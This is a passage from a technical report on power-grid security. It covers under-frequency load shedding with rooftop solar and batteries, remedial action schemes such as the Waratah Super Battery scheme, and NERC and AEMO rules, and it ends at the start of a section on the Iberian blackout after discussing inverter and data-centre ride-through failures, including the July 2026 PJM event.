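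Dynamic arming keeps the decision in the substation, so it needs no link to the control centre, but it relies on a measurement of flow direction that can be out of date. A feeder might be importing 1 MW under a cloud when the relay takes its reading and exporting 2 MW four minutes later, with the relay still armed. Conversely, if a voltage dip trips the rooftop panels on an exporting feeder, the feeder becomes a load, but its relay may stay disarmed until the next reading. More frequent readings would reduce both errors.

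Dynamic arming also cannot restore the relief lost when solar panels supply part of a feeder's load. For example, a substation might have three feeders, two importing 6 MW and 3 MW and the third exporting 2 MW. A single relay that disconnects all three gives 7 MW of relief. Separate relays with reverse-flow blocking give 9 MW and keep customers on the exporting feeder supplied, but the same feeders might provide 30 MW at night.

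Network companies can add more feeders to the scheme to make up the difference. *Distributed PV Integration*, a page from ESIG, an association of grid engineers, reports that South Australia had added about 200 MW of load. However, a block with enough load at noon can be far too large after dark, which risks shedding too much. The load in each block therefore needs adjusting as well as increasing.

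Money has slowed the work elsewhere. Australia's energy regulator, AER (2022), approved A$30.5 million in 2020 prices for South Australia's relays and better voltage management together, so the cost of dynamic arming alone was lower. In Victoria, Powercor considered three ways to move UFLS closer to customers:

- **New relays on 22-kilovolt feeders** would cost A$22.3 million for 2026–31, which would pay for about half of a programme ending in 2036. Powercor prefers this option.
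- **New software in existing relays** would cost A$7.4 million over the same five years. Some relays cannot run it, and without coordination across a substation, shedding the loaded feeders could leave an exporting feeder overloading the equipment in reverse.
- **Shedding through smart meters** would be the most precise. Powercor rejected it because fewer than 9% of its meters have the function and nobody has tested their speed or reliability.

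AEMO was more hopeful about meters. It found in its case studies that on loops supplying mostly households, meters might offer about as much sheddable load as new 22-kilovolt relays, possibly at a lower cost. Powercor has a financial reason to prefer new equipment, because regulated network companies earn a return on approved investment. Its objection about testing is still strong, because a last-resort scheme cannot depend on a function that nobody has shown to work within a fraction of a second.

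The benefit of new relays also varies. On a loop around Swan Hill with a 50 MW solar farm, moving load shedding from 66 to 22 kilovolts typically made another 5 to 10 MW of load available, even assuming the older relays already had reverse-flow blocking.

By July 2026, progress was uneven. AEMO reports that it approved a plan from AusNet, the Victorian transmission owner, to fix loops that contain large wind and solar farms. The regulator ruled that the plan did not comply with an incentive scheme for network performance, so AusNet proposed removing the exporting feeders from UFLS instead. This would stop UFLS from cutting off supply when frequency is already low, but it would not add any load to shed. Networks in New South Wales and Queensland need better meters before they can reliably detect reverse flow on their UFLS circuits. AEMO has also found customers whose loads should have been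 included in UFLS but were not.

South Australia has another safeguard in the dispatch program. If the lines that bring power in from Victoria trip, the state immediately loses those imports, and UFLS has to shed about as much load. Since October 2020, according to AEMO's *Adapting and managing Under Frequency Load Shedding at times of low demand*, an expanded set of constraints has limited imports over the Heywood interconnector to reduce the risk of a statewide blackout after such a separation. For example, if only 300 MW were available to shed at noon, an import limit near 300 MW would keep the possible shortfall close to what the relays could shed. To set this limit, the dispatch software needs an accurate, current figure for sheddable load. South Australia and Victoria now have live measurements of their total sheddable load, but the other mainland states do not.

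### What fast batteries can add

A battery can raise its output in a fraction of a second, before UFLS has to act. The low-inertia grid in the example had 50 GW·s of kinetic energy and lost 2.5 GW. Suppose it also had 1.5 GW of batteries that delivered their full response 0.2 seconds after the loss. Frequency would have fallen to 49.75 Hz by then, and the remaining shortfall of 1 GW would lower it by only 0.5 Hz per second. Frequency would reach 49.0 Hz 1.7 seconds after the loss instead of 0.8, giving other generators more time to respond.

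AEMO found that a significant share of Australia's battery fleet responds about 0.5 to 1 second late when the disturbance includes a voltage dip. The ride-through controls hold the battery at its earlier output after the fault has cleared, even though frequency is falling. In the example, with an extra half-second of delay, frequency reaches 49.0 Hz after 0.95 seconds, and most of the benefit is lost. With an extra second, the first block of customers is disconnected before the batteries respond.

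These delays are a serious weakness because large losses of generation often begin with a fault, which causes a voltage dip. Australia's registration tests change the frequency but keep the voltage normal, so they miss the delays. AEMO is considering a test that includes a dip. AEMO typically saw the delay in grid-following batteries, while grid-forming batteries generally responded as expected once the fault had cleared. About half of the battery projects awaiting connection to Australia's main grid propose to use grid-forming controls.

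Batteries may also have little reserve left when a sudden loss occurs. AEMO describes periods when wind and solar plants produce less than forecast and frequency drifts down without any sudden failure. Batteries respond to the drift and use up reserve that AEMO is counting on for a sudden loss. A large battery response concentrated at one end of a weak interconnector can also overload or destabilise it. AEMO's 2025 review found that planned batteries were spread widely enough to avoid this, but AEMO continues to monitor Queensland, whose only alternating-current link to the other states is a single double-circuit line.

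Batteries will therefore probably make UFLS operate less often, but they don't justify removing load from it. Planners could count a battery's response when they calculate how fast frequency will fall, if the battery has passed a test with a realistic voltage dip and its reserve is guaranteed. UFLS relays should still cover enough customers to stop the fall in frequency if that response fails. UKERC notes that the 2019 event in Britain had already shown the need to check whether companies deliver the grid services they are paid for.

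Batteries may be most useful at midday, when sheddable load is lowest and many of them are charging. A battery that switches from charging at 100 MW to discharging at 100 MW gives the grid 200 MW of relief without cutting anyone off. European rules require that, before the first UFLS stage, storage drawing power either make this switch or, if it cannot do so in time, disconnect. The relief available depends on the battery's schedule, since the same battery provides only 100 MW if it has finished charging and nothing more if it is already discharging at full power.

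## Remedial action schemes

Under-frequency load shedding (UFLS) can respond to almost any loss of generation, but only once frequency has fallen. A remedial action scheme (RAS) covers fewer events and acts sooner. Engineers study a particular event in advance, such as the loss of a heavily loaded line, work out which action would keep the grid within its limits, and program equipment to take it as soon as the event happens. Operators can then send more power over existing lines, so the grid may come to depend on the scheme every day.

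### From arming to action

Suppose a power station sends its output to a city over two long lines, and a scheme trips some of the station's generators if either line trips. The scheme can act only when it is armed, and it is armed only above a set flow. When the lines are lightly loaded, either one can carry the whole flow, so tripping a generator would cause a disturbance for no benefit. An operator can arm the scheme by hand, or a controller can arm it automatically based on measured flows, which some schemes take from the energy management system (EMS).

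The scheme then needs a trigger. An event-based trigger is the cause of the trouble, usually an open breaker or a trip signal from a line relay. A response-based trigger is an effect, such as an overloaded line or low voltage. Event-based schemes are faster because they do not wait for the effect to develop, but they cover only the events on their list. Response-based schemes can cover unlisted causes, but they are slower and more likely to mistake one condition for another.

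AEMO prefers triggers based on which lines are in service, because the cause and the right action are both known. It considers a scheme much harder to build, and sometimes unviable, when the cause could be almost anything. It gives the example of the line between Queensland and New South Wales, which could become unstable after a large enough loss of generation anywhere south of Queensland.

Once triggered, the scheme's logic selects an action, often from a look-up table that lists which generators to trip for each line and flow level. A communication link carries the command to the equipment. Tripping generators or reducing their output relieves lines that carry surplus power out of an area, while shedding load relieves lines that supply an area short of power. A scheme can also switch lines, for instance opening one to divert power from an overloaded path.

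If a relay takes 20 milliseconds to detect a fault, its signal takes 15 to reach the controller, the logic takes 10, the command takes another 15 and the generator's breaker takes 50, the remedial action scheme takes 110 milliseconds in all. During that time, the generators that can no longer export all their power speed up. If they accelerate steadily, their rotor angles advance with the square of the time, so a scheme that takes 160 milliseconds lets them advance about twice as far. In AEMO's simulations of south-west Victoria, small changes in a scheme's operating time could decide whether the grid stayed stable.

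A local scheme has its measurements, logic and breakers in one substation and needs no long-distance link. A wide-area scheme collects measurements from many substations and sends commands to others. It can solve problems that no single substation could detect, but it has more components that can fail.

### How a scheme raises a transfer limit

If each of the two lines can carry 1,000 MW alone, N-1 security limits the transfer to 1,000 MW. A scheme that trips 600 MW of generation when a line trips can raise the limit to 1,600 MW, or 800 MW on each line. After a trip, the remaining line carries 1,600 MW for a fraction of a second and then 1,000 MW.

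The city is now 600 MW short, so other generators must hold that much in reserve. Most of those generators need to be on the city's side of the lines. If generators on the sending side supply 10% of the replacement power, the surviving line carries 1,060 MW, and the scheme must trip about 667 MW in total to bring the flow down to 1,000 MW.

If the scheme fails, the surviving line carries 160% of its limit. If that limit is thermal, the conductor heats up over several minutes, which might give operators time to reduce the flow, but the line's distance relay might trip first. A relay that only just meets the North American loadability rule would not trip at 160% of the line's rating at normal voltage, but would trip if voltage fell to about 95% of normal, assuming a load angle of 30 degrees. The city would then lose the full 1,600 MW. If the limit is a stability limit, the generators could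 fall out of step within a second or two, before anyone could act.

Automated dispatch will use the higher limit whenever generation behind the lines is cheaper than generation in the city. N-1 security then depends on the scheme in every hour that the flow exceeds 1,000 MW, even if no line trips for years. When technicians take the scheme out of service, the limit must return to 1,000 MW, and up to 600 MW of generation must come from elsewhere.

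Tasmania's grid relies on remedial action schemes. AEMO's *2025 General Power System Risk Review Report* (2025) describes one that lets lines with two circuits operate at up to 95% of their thermal rating. If both circuits were loaded that heavily and there was no other path, losing one would load the other to 190% of its rating until the scheme tripped generators or reduced their output. A second scheme covers the loss of Basslink, an undersea cable to the mainland whose flow can far exceed the next-largest loss on the island. It automatically arms blocks of load and generating units and can trip them within milliseconds. AEMO reports that both schemes have operated successfully over many years.

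### The Waratah Super Battery scheme

The network company Transgrid enabled a much larger scheme in New South Wales at 17:58 on 1 August 2025, according to a market notice reproduced in WattClarity's *Recapping operations at Waratah BESS (including enablement for SIPS) … to August 2025* (2025). The AER says the scheme is meant to raise the amount of power that lines from the north and south of the state can carry to Sydney, Newcastle and Wollongong.

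Transgrid (2025) put the cost of the control system at A$16 million, far less than that of a new transmission line. The system monitors 36 lines in real time, 18 of which are normally enabled as triggers, according to AEMO's 2026 review. It arms itself when grid conditions require it. If the loss of a line would overload others, the system signals the battery to inject power and instructs selected generators to adjust their output (Energy-Storage.news, *Akaysha Energy’s ‘giant shock absorber’ Waratah Super Battery switched on in Australia*). It responds within seconds, which is slower than Tasmania's scheme but usually fast enough when a line is heating up.

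Pairing a battery with generators avoids the frequency drop caused by tripping generation alone. In the two-line example, a battery in the city could supply 600 MW while generators at the far end cut their output by 600 MW. The flow would drop to 1,000 MW, but total supply would stay the same, so frequency would barely change. To supply 600 MW for 15 minutes, the battery's owner has to keep 150 megawatt-hours in reserve and cannot sell that energy in the meantime.

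The scheme also depends on the battery's own equipment. After one of its transformers failed, the battery ran at 350 MW. Energy-Storage.news' *Waratah Super Battery transformer replacement scheduled for Q3 2026 delivery in Australia* reported that it still met its obligations to the scheme at that level. Its full obligation is evidently larger, since it discharged 701 MW on 9 September 2026 in what Energy-Storage.news' *Akaysha Energy’s Waratah Super Battery tests full SIPS obligation* interprets as a test at the full contracted level. A battery limited to 350 MW can provide only half of that relief, so the dispatch program needs a lower transfer limit while a transformer is out.

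### North American rules

NERC's glossary defines a RAS by its automatic response to predetermined grid conditions. The definition excludes relays that isolate faults, automatic reclosing, out-of-step tripping, generator governors, and devices that disconnect a single line or transformer to protect it from damage. It also excludes UFLS and undervoltage load shedding by separate relays, but includes a central controller that sheds load when voltage is low.

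NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2016), better known as PRC-012-2, sets the rules for these schemes. Before a company puts a scheme into service, retires one or changes how it works, it must send the design and supporting studies to the reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees the grid across a wide area. The coordinator normally has four months to review them, and the company must resolve any reliability problems before it gets approval. NERC chose the reliability coordinator because it has the widest view of neighbouring schemes and is less likely than the owner to have a stake in the outcome. A separate planning body re-evaluates each scheme at least every five years.

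Some changes to a scheme need no review because they do not count as functional changes. In one of NERC's examples, a scheme arms when the combined flow on two lines exceeds 500 MW. Lowering that level to 450 MW is not a functional change, but it is one if a new load is connected partway along one of the lines and the scheme has to monitor three line sections instead of two. The distinction saves work on small adjustments, but it also lets a company change an arming level to suit new flow patterns without independent approval.

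The standard has two tests for the failure of a single component, one for false operation and one for failure to operate. In the first, if a faulty component trips 600 MW in the two-line example while both lines are healthy, the grid must stay stable without cascading, and voltages and flows must remain within limits. In the second, when a line trips, the grid must still meet the performance requirements for that event even if one component fails. A scheme that relied on a single communication link would fail the second test, because losing the link would leave the surviving line at 160%.

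The owner can pass the second test by duplicating components. It could also arm 800 MW in four equal blocks, so that 600 MW still trips if one breaker sticks, but the grid would then lose 800 MW whenever everything worked. Duplication has a cost too. Suppose each controller has a 1% chance of missing a real line trip and a 1% chance of mistaking some other disturbance for one, and that the controllers fail independently:

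| Arrangement | Misses a real trip | Acts on a false one |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | 1% | 1% |
| Two, either can act | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two, both must agree | 2% | 0.01% |
| Three, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Three controllers with voting give the best balance, but voting protects only against independent failures. If all three contain the same programming error or the same wrong look-up table, they will all produce the same wrong output.

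Neither test applies to a scheme that the reliability coordinator designates as "limited impact". To qualify, a scheme must not be able to cause or contribute to cascading, uncontrolled separation, instability, voltage collapse or poorly damped oscillations, either by operating falsely or by failing to operate. It may still allow a line to exceed its rating if studies show that the harm stays local. Schemes that regional bodies in the west and northeast had already classed as minor received the designation automatically. In the west, that class covered schemes whose failure would cause the loss of less than 300 MW of load and less than 1,000 MW of generation, and would not violate the region's performance rules.

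The exemption spares owners the expense of duplicating equipment whose failure would do little damage. But the damage depends on how much power is flowing. In the two-line example, a failure at 1,050 MW would overload the surviving line by 5%, which operators could correct by redispatch. At 1,600 MW, a failure could disconnect the whole power station. A designation based on studies of moderate flows may no longer be justified if dispatch regularly uses the full limit.

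European rules leave more to operators' judgement. The European Union's 2017 guideline on transmission system operation requires an operator that uses a special protection scheme (the European term for a remedial action scheme) to assess the consequences of incorrect operation and coordinate the scheme with affected neighbours. The scheme must also be about as reliable as the main protection on grid equipment. The guideline therefore sets a standard for the device itself, while NERC's tests concern what happens to the grid when part of the device fails. The guideline has no equivalent of NERC's limited-impact class and does not require an outside coordinator to approve a scheme before it enters service.

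### A look-up table and an unstudied dispatch

A scheme can fail with every component in working order if its table does not fit the conditions. Suppose the power station in the two-line example has three 200 MW gas units, A, B and C, and shares the lines with other generators and a wind farm. Engineers studied hours of high flow, found all three units at full output, and wrote this table:

| Combined flow before the trip | Units to trip | Generation removed in the studies |
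|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 MW | None | 0 MW |
| 1,001–1,200 MW | A | 200 MW |
| 1,201–1,400 MW | A and B | 400 MW |
| 1,401–1,600 MW | A, B and C | 600 MW |

On a windy night, the dispatch program turns each gas unit down to 80 MW and the wind farm makes up the difference, so the flow is still 1,600 MW. When a line trips, the scheme trips all three units as designed, but this removes only 240 MW. The surviving line then carries 1,360 MW, 36% above its limit. The scheme has also disconnected three synchronous machines, along with their inertia and fault current, from an area that now relies mostly on wind.

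The error is in the transfer limit as much as in the table. The limit was never really 1,600 MW. It was

1,000 MW + the present output of the generators that the scheme will trip

On the windy night, this formula gives 1,240 MW. A dispatch program that used it would either reduce the flow or keep the gas units at a higher output. Alternatively, the scheme could measure each generator's output and add wind turbines to the trip list until it had enough generation to trip. Both remedies need more live data than a fixed table does, and neither helps if the problem is somewhere the scheme does not monitor.

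AEMO's 2026 review describes such a problem. In south-west Victoria, wind farms connect to 500-kilovolt lines between Heywood and Moorabool. If both lines trip, schemes disconnect generation to keep the links between South Australia and the eastern states stable. When local wind output and South Australian exports are both high, the schemes could disconnect a very large amount of generation at once. Power would then surge south from Queensland to replace it. If the line from Queensland was already heavily loaded, it could become unstable even though the schemes had worked as designed.

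The margin depends heavily on how dispatch loads that line. AEMO's simulations for 2025 and 2026 found that when the line is at maximum flow, losing less than 1,500 MW of generation in Victoria could make it unstable. In a case with low demand and a flow of 1,000 MW, the grid survived the loss of more than 2,000 MW in New South Wales. AEMO forecasts that southward flow in 2030 will reach 1,000 MW about 15% of the time and 1,350 MW 1% of the time. High flow should rarely coincide with a large loss of generation, but a cheaper dispatch schedule could make this more common without breaking any existing limit.

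### Schemes that act on each other

Two schemes that each work correctly alone can together cut too much generation. Suppose the two-line corridor already had an older, response-based scheme that cuts 300 MW of generation when a line has been above 120% of its limit for 0.1 seconds. The newer scheme takes 0.2 seconds to trip its 600 MW. After a line trips, the surviving line is at 160%, so the older scheme operates before the newer one has finished, and together they remove 900 MW. The surviving line then carries a safe 700 MW, but the grid has lost 900 MW of generation. If operators hold only 700 MW of fast reserve, frequency could fall far enough for UFLS to disconnect customers.

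Engineers can fix this pair by giving the older scheme a longer delay. Other combinations are harder to find. One scheme can trigger another by shifting power onto a line that the other monitors. Two schemes can also be set to trip the same generator, so the second to operate gets no relief from it. Ten schemes make 45 pairs and 20 make 190, not counting groups of three or different patterns of dispatch. Both the owner's documents and the coordinator's review under *Remedial Action Schemes* have to address these interactions, including those with ordinary protection.

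Australia has less developed models, tools and rules for these schemes. In its 2025 review, AEMO found that computer models of schemes were often limited, particularly early in a project, which makes interactions hard to simulate. Some control-room tools did not display the schemes or their status. AEMO's 2022 design guidelines are not binding, and companies told it that the main rule on when a scheme is necessary could be interpreted in different ways. Project planners also tend to consider the loss of several lines late, when a complex scheme may be the only remedy left.

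The same review cites three incidents as evidence of what unexpected operation can do:

- In September 2016, South Australia lost three transmission lines. Protection settings at nine wind farms then cut output by 456 MW, and a statewide blackout followed.
- In May 2021, the cascade that began at Queensland's Callide power station disconnected more than 3,000 MW of generation and 2,000 MW of load.
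- In February 2024, two 500-kilovolt lines in Victoria tripped, and a further 2,690 MW of generation was lost, including all four units at the Loy Yang A power station.

These events were serious, but AEMO attributes them mainly to protection and settings at power stations and on lines. None is a clear case of two remedial action schemes triggering each other. AEMO calls unexpected operation infrequent and says the risk is difficult to quantify. Its argument that the risk will grow is mostly a forecast, based on schemes becoming more numerous and complex and on changes in the grid conditions that the older ones were designed for. The forecast seems reasonable, since the windy-night error needs only a change in dispatch, but nobody has yet reliably quantified it.

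Planners continue to propose new schemes. In 2026, AEMO reported that its Victorian planning arm had identified the need for another scheme at the border with South Australia, to work alongside one designed for the loss of that state's interconnectors. It was also reviewing the settings of a third, at the Portland aluminium smelter. Planners of HumeLink, a new 500-kilovolt line in New South Wales, first considered a scheme that would rapidly disconnect large amounts of generation and load, but later studies suggested that something simpler might be enough.

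### When to use something else

AEMO now recommends a RAS mainly where a known event poses a risk for much of the year and the scheme can be simple. For dangerous combinations that occur only briefly, it prefers to change the dispatch in advance. Australian rules allow a "protected event", an unlikely failure that operators may treat as an ordinary one. The only protected event so far was used to limit flows into South Australia during destructive winds. AEMO suggests that the dispatch program could choose the cheapest option among reducing flows between states, buying more frequency reserve and limiting generation in one area. For example, it could limit the generation that a RAS would trip.

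A dispatch constraint acts before the fault, so it need not work within milliseconds and cannot trip anything by mistake. But it costs money every hour it binds, whereas a scheme costs little until it operates. Extra reserve may be the cheapest precaution. ACEN Australia, a renewable energy developer, argued for buying it locally in a submission summarised in AEMO's *2025 GPSRR Final Consultation Report* (2025). The company has an interest in avoiding limits on its wind and solar plants, but its claim that reserve prices had held steady or fallen over five years as volumes rose fits AEMO's view that new batteries are making reserve cheap.

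Tesla and AEMO also disagreed in the consultation about adding schemes to guard against other controls. Tesla, which manufactures batteries, opposed extra schemes to limit sudden changes in battery output. AEMO replied that a malfunction could swing a battery from one extreme of its output to the other in less than a cycle, and that this risk was serious enough to consider such schemes.

AEMO has proposed binding requirements for all schemes, including a cap on the generation or load each may trip, limits on complexity, detailed computer models and periodic reviews of the design assumptions. In July 2026, a year after the recommendation, it was still working out the scope of the project.

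## Disconnection of inverters and data centres by their own protection

Designers of a remedial action scheme have to assume how much generation or load the grid could lose at once. Solar plants, batteries and data centres make that harder to predict because their own protection can disconnect many of them together. The grid can then lose thousands of megawatts after a fault, even if relays clear it correctly in under a tenth of a second. Ride-through is the ability to stay connected during a brief voltage or frequency disturbance.

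### Protection inside an inverter

The transistors in an inverter can fail within milliseconds if voltage or current exceeds their rating, so manufacturers build in several fast trips. An overcurrent trip guards the transistors if the current limiter reacts too slowly. Voltage trips respond to readings that are too low or too high. Voltage sags during a fault and can overshoot for a fraction of a cycle when the breakers open. An inverter that averages its reading over a whole cycle may ignore the overshoot, while one that responds to the instantaneous peak may trip.

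Frequency trips are prone to false readings. An inverter calculates frequency from the angle of the voltage waveform, and a fault can shift that angle abruptly:

apparent frequency error = phase jump in degrees ÷ (360 × measuring time)

If the angle jumps back by 20 degrees and the inverter measures frequency over one cycle, a sixtieth of a second, it registers 56.7 Hz on a grid running at 60 Hz, which is 3.3 Hz too low. If it measures over six cycles, the same jump makes the reading less than 0.6 Hz too low.

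A phase jump can also cause a trip directly. The phase-locked loop may lose track of the grid voltage, leaving the controls without a reference angle. Some inverters trip on any sudden phase jump, as some loss-of-mains relays did in Britain in 2019.

The DC side of an inverter, where the panels or batteries connect, has its own protection, which can trip on high voltage, excess current, or unequal voltages on the two halves of the circuit. A capacitor there stores a little energy between the panels and the transistors. Suppose the capacitor in a 1 MW inverter holds 10 kilojoules at 1,000 volts, and a fault pulls grid voltage down to 30% of normal. With its current limited to 1.1 times the rating, the inverter can deliver only 0.33 MW while the panels still supply 1 MW. After 10 milliseconds the capacitor has absorbed another 6.7 kilojoules and its voltage has risen to about 1,290 volts. The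 real rise would be smaller, because panels supply less current at higher voltage, but the controls have very little time to respond.

Some of these trips protect hardware more than others. Excess voltage can destroy a transistor. A frequency of 57 Hz can damage the blades of a steam turbine but does little harm to power electronics, so manufacturers can usually relax the frequency trip setting at low risk.

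Conventional power stations differ in age and design, so one voltage dip rarely trips many of them. Inverters from one manufacturer often run the same software with the same default settings. If 40 plants each had an independent 5% chance of tripping during a dip, two would trip on average, and almost never more than seven. If all 40 had identical settings and experienced a similar dip, they could all stay connected or all trip together.

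### Solar losses after ordinary faults

FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) refers to a dozen NERC reports on how inverters behave in disturbances. They found that some plants "are not configured or programmed to support grid voltage and frequency", and so cut their output or trip. NERC's investigations include these four:

| Event | Solar output lost | Main causes |
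|---|---|---|
| Blue Cut fire, California, August 2016 | About 1,200 MW | False frequency readings (about 700 MW), momentary cessation (about 450 MW) |
| Canyon 2 fire, California, October 2017 | About 900 MW | Momentary cessation, brief overvoltage |
| Odessa, Texas, May 2021 | 1,112 MW | Loss of synchronism in the phase-locked loop (389 MW), overvoltage at the inverter (269 MW) |
| Odessa, Texas, June 2022 | 1,711 MW | Overcurrent (459 MW), phase jump (385 MW), overvoltage (295 MW), unbalanced DC voltage (211 MW) |

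In the 2016 event, inverters tripped because they measured the grid's frequency as below 57 Hz when it had stayed above 59.8 Hz. The manufacturer added a delay to the frequency trip, and that problem did not recur in 2017, but inverters tripped on overvoltage instead. The second Odessa event also came a year after the first, in the same area and with some of the same causes. In April 2023, a fault in Utah caused the western grid to lose 921 MW of solar output.

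The 2022 event in Texas began when a surge arrester failed at a gas-fired power station. The grid lost 2,555 MW of generation, including 844 MW from conventional units. Frequency fell to about 59.7 Hz, the level at which Texas begins disconnecting large customers under contract. Texas plans its reserves to cover the loss of its two largest generating units, about 2,750 MW, and this single fault caused a loss nearly that large. Contingency analysis that removes only the faulted equipment from the model would have missed most of the loss. Overvoltage trips also contributed to the Iberian blackout of April 2025.

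### How data centres leave the grid

Data centres protect their computers by switching to backup power. According to POWER Magazine, a static switch first operates in a fraction of a cycle, then an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) supplies the computers from its battery, and a signal starts the generators. The computers keep running, so the protection has worked as the owner intended.

Under a widely used industry curve, computer equipment should tolerate a complete loss of voltage for 20 milliseconds and a drop to 70% of nominal voltage for half a second. A line relay and breaker that clear a fault in three cycles take 50 milliseconds on a 60 Hz system. A nearby fault can therefore cause a voltage drop outside the curve's limits even when the line's protection works as designed.

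A data centre's uninterruptible power supply (UPS) could run the computers for the few cycles that a voltage dip lasts and then return them to the grid. But transmission lines often reclose automatically after a fault, and if the fault is still there, each attempt causes another dip. Some UPS controls count these dips, and after three in a minute they move the load to the generators until someone resets the controls.

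This combination caused a loss of load in July 2024. A surge arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia, and reclosing produced six faults in 82 seconds. Relays cleared every fault, but about 60 data centres moved roughly 1,500 MW to backup power. Staff had to reconnect much of the load by hand, which took hours.

NERC's *2026 State of Reliability* report records more such losses. According to the American Public Power Association, two in 2025 exceeded 1,000 MW and many more exceeded 100 MW. Utility Dive, citing the report, describes two losses in February 2025, one of 1.8 GW after a transmission fault and a separate one of 428 MW. PJM puts a loss in Virginia on 17 February at about 1,500 MW. This is probably the 1.8 GW event, but it is unclear why the figures differ. In Texas, such problems were still "faint signals" in 2025, according to the *2025 Assessment of Reliability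 Performance* by Texas RE, which oversees reliability standards in the state.

### 22 July 2026

The largest loss of data-centre load so far in PJM's territory came at 07:56 on 22 July 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents PJM's account and preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility. A conductor pulled free of its sleeve on a 230-kilovolt line, and two phases short-circuited. Relays cleared the fault in two to three cycles, both initially and after each reclosing, but about 3,800 MW of data-centre load still moved to backup power.

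Frequency rose only to 60.092 Hz because PJM belongs to the very large eastern grid. On the Texas grid, with the kinetic energy that ERCOT recorded on 17 June 2026, the same loss would initially raise frequency by 0.38 Hz per second (60 × 3,800 ÷ (2 × 301,016)). UFLS cannot correct a surplus. Governors have to reduce generation fast enough to keep power stations from tripping on high frequency, because those trips could turn the surplus into a shortage.

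Voltage also rises, as it does when UFLS sheds load. Capacitor banks that supported voltage under heavy load stay connected and add to the rise. Dominion recorded a first loss of 2,970 MW at 07:56:33 and a second of 1,099 MW at 07:57:40. PJM says the high voltage after the first loss triggered the second. If so, each data centre that disconnected made further disconnections more likely.

The evidence for that sequence isn't conclusive yet. Two more reclosing attempts came 10 and 15 seconds before the second loss, so repeated dips may have contributed. PJM's load readings also show nearly the full drop by 07:56:45, almost a minute before the time Dominion gives for the second loss.

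Overvoltage protection and operators disconnected capacitor banks, and two reactors came into service to absorb reactive power. PJM cut generation and brought its imbalance back within limits in nine minutes. Customers returned to the grid within 30 minutes. A return that fast needs coordination, because supply would fall short if 3,800 MW of load came back at once just after dispatch had reduced generation.

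The event also exposed problems for other protection schemes. One data centre fed current back into the fault three times, so line relays may have to allow for a source where engineers had assumed only load. A data centre already on backup power has no grid load left to shed if UFLS later disconnects its feeder.

### Ride-through standards for inverters

NERC wrote three related standards for inverter plants:

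- **PRC-028** requires plants to install equipment that records disturbances.
- **PRC-029** sets the voltage and frequency limits within which they must stay connected and keep supporting the grid.
- **PRC-030** requires owners to investigate unexpected changes in output and correct the cause.

FERC approved PRC-028 and PRC-030 in February 2025 and PRC-029 in July. PRC-029 took effect on 1 October 2026, but existing plants have more time to install the recorders that would show whether they comply. FERC wants all the inverter standards in force before 2030.

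Under PRC-029, a solar plant or battery must stay connected for at least 0.32 seconds when voltage is close to zero, and for six seconds when it is between 70% and 90% of nominal. Both periods are much longer than a normally cleared fault. Plants must also tolerate frequency changing at up to 5 Hz per second, and phase jumps of up to 25 degrees when lines switch without a fault.

Better models should help engineers find bad settings before a fault exposes them. In February 2026 FERC approved standards that require planners to compare their grid models with actual events at least every 24 months. Texas RE reports that a further standard on planning studies passed its final ballot in July 2026, and that one on operational studies passed a ballot in August. These studies affect dispatch because they determine how large a loss the limits must allow for.

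### The alert and proposed rules for data centres

Data centres had no equivalent obligations. A 2025 NERC survey found that utilities generally lacked specific procedures for modelling and connecting large loads (Lauby, 2026, *NERC Large Load Actions*). On 4 May 2026 NERC issued its highest level of alert. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that these loads can drop or oscillate within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond.

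The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven actions for grid companies. They include collecting the settings that move a data centre to backup power and adding large load losses to the list of contingencies. Companies had to report their progress by 3 August but face no penalty for failing to act. The alert also calls for normally cleared faults to cause no loss of firm load. This excludes reductions that customers initiate, such as the losses in Virginia, for which the alert calls for utilities to work with customers on ride-through where possible.

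On 16 July, six days before the largest loss, FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards and registration rules. The deadline is 31 December 2026, according to PJM. In August, NERC (2026) published three drafts covering the connection and modelling of computational loads, operational data, and protection coordination with disturbance monitoring. According to an ERCOT (2026) presentation, the drafts leave out technical details that are still evolving or may vary by region. They set no minimum requirements for voltage or frequency ride-through. PJM expects those requirements in 2027.

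Registration would make NERC's standards binding on data-centre owners and operators. The first draft covered sites of at least 20 MW connected at 60 kilovolts. By October the thresholds had risen to 50 MW and 100 kilovolts (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). The higher thresholds spare smaller owners a lot of paperwork, but they may miss part of the problem, because the data centres that disconnected in July 2024 averaged only about 25 MW each. Some would count as parts of larger sites, but others could stay exempt even though their settings made them act together.

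NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM's proposal, filed on 16 November, aims to keep computational loads connected during transmission disturbances (PJM, 2026). Texas has moved faster, and the first facilities built to its new ride-through standard were about to start up that month, according to Cooper's (2026) *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*. Cooper runs a company that sells power equipment to data centres, so he has an interest in firm rules.

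### Could ride-through damage equipment?

Owners object that staying connected could damage their equipment. A computer power supply that draws constant power takes 43% more current at 70% of normal voltage, and excess voltage can break down insulation or transistors. Owners of older solar and wind plants also argued that some of their inverters could not meet PRC-029 without new hardware.

NERC exempts inverter plants already in service when PRC-029 took effect from specific requirements if their owners document a hardware limit. The exemption ends when the owners replace that hardware, and a setting that can be changed in software does not qualify. For data centres, the May alert calls for better ride-through only "up to equipment capability limitations". A NERC working group has since drafted a minimum level of performance, which regions could make stricter.

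Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said after the July event that the data centres were "too sensitive" and were disconnecting too early for a normally cleared fault. He compared them to early inverters, whose settings caused similar trips.

For short dips, the operators have the better case. A data centre's battery can supply the computers while voltage is low, and the site can return to grid power as soon as voltage recovers. The objection is stronger for sustained high voltage, where keeping the load connected may stress the equipment. It is also stronger at existing sites, where the owner may have to replace a UPS instead of changing a setting. Dominion's two main data-centre clusters already have maximum loads of about 4,250 MW and 2,190 MW, so rules that covered only new connections would leave a very large loss of load possible.

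## The Iberian blackout of April 2025

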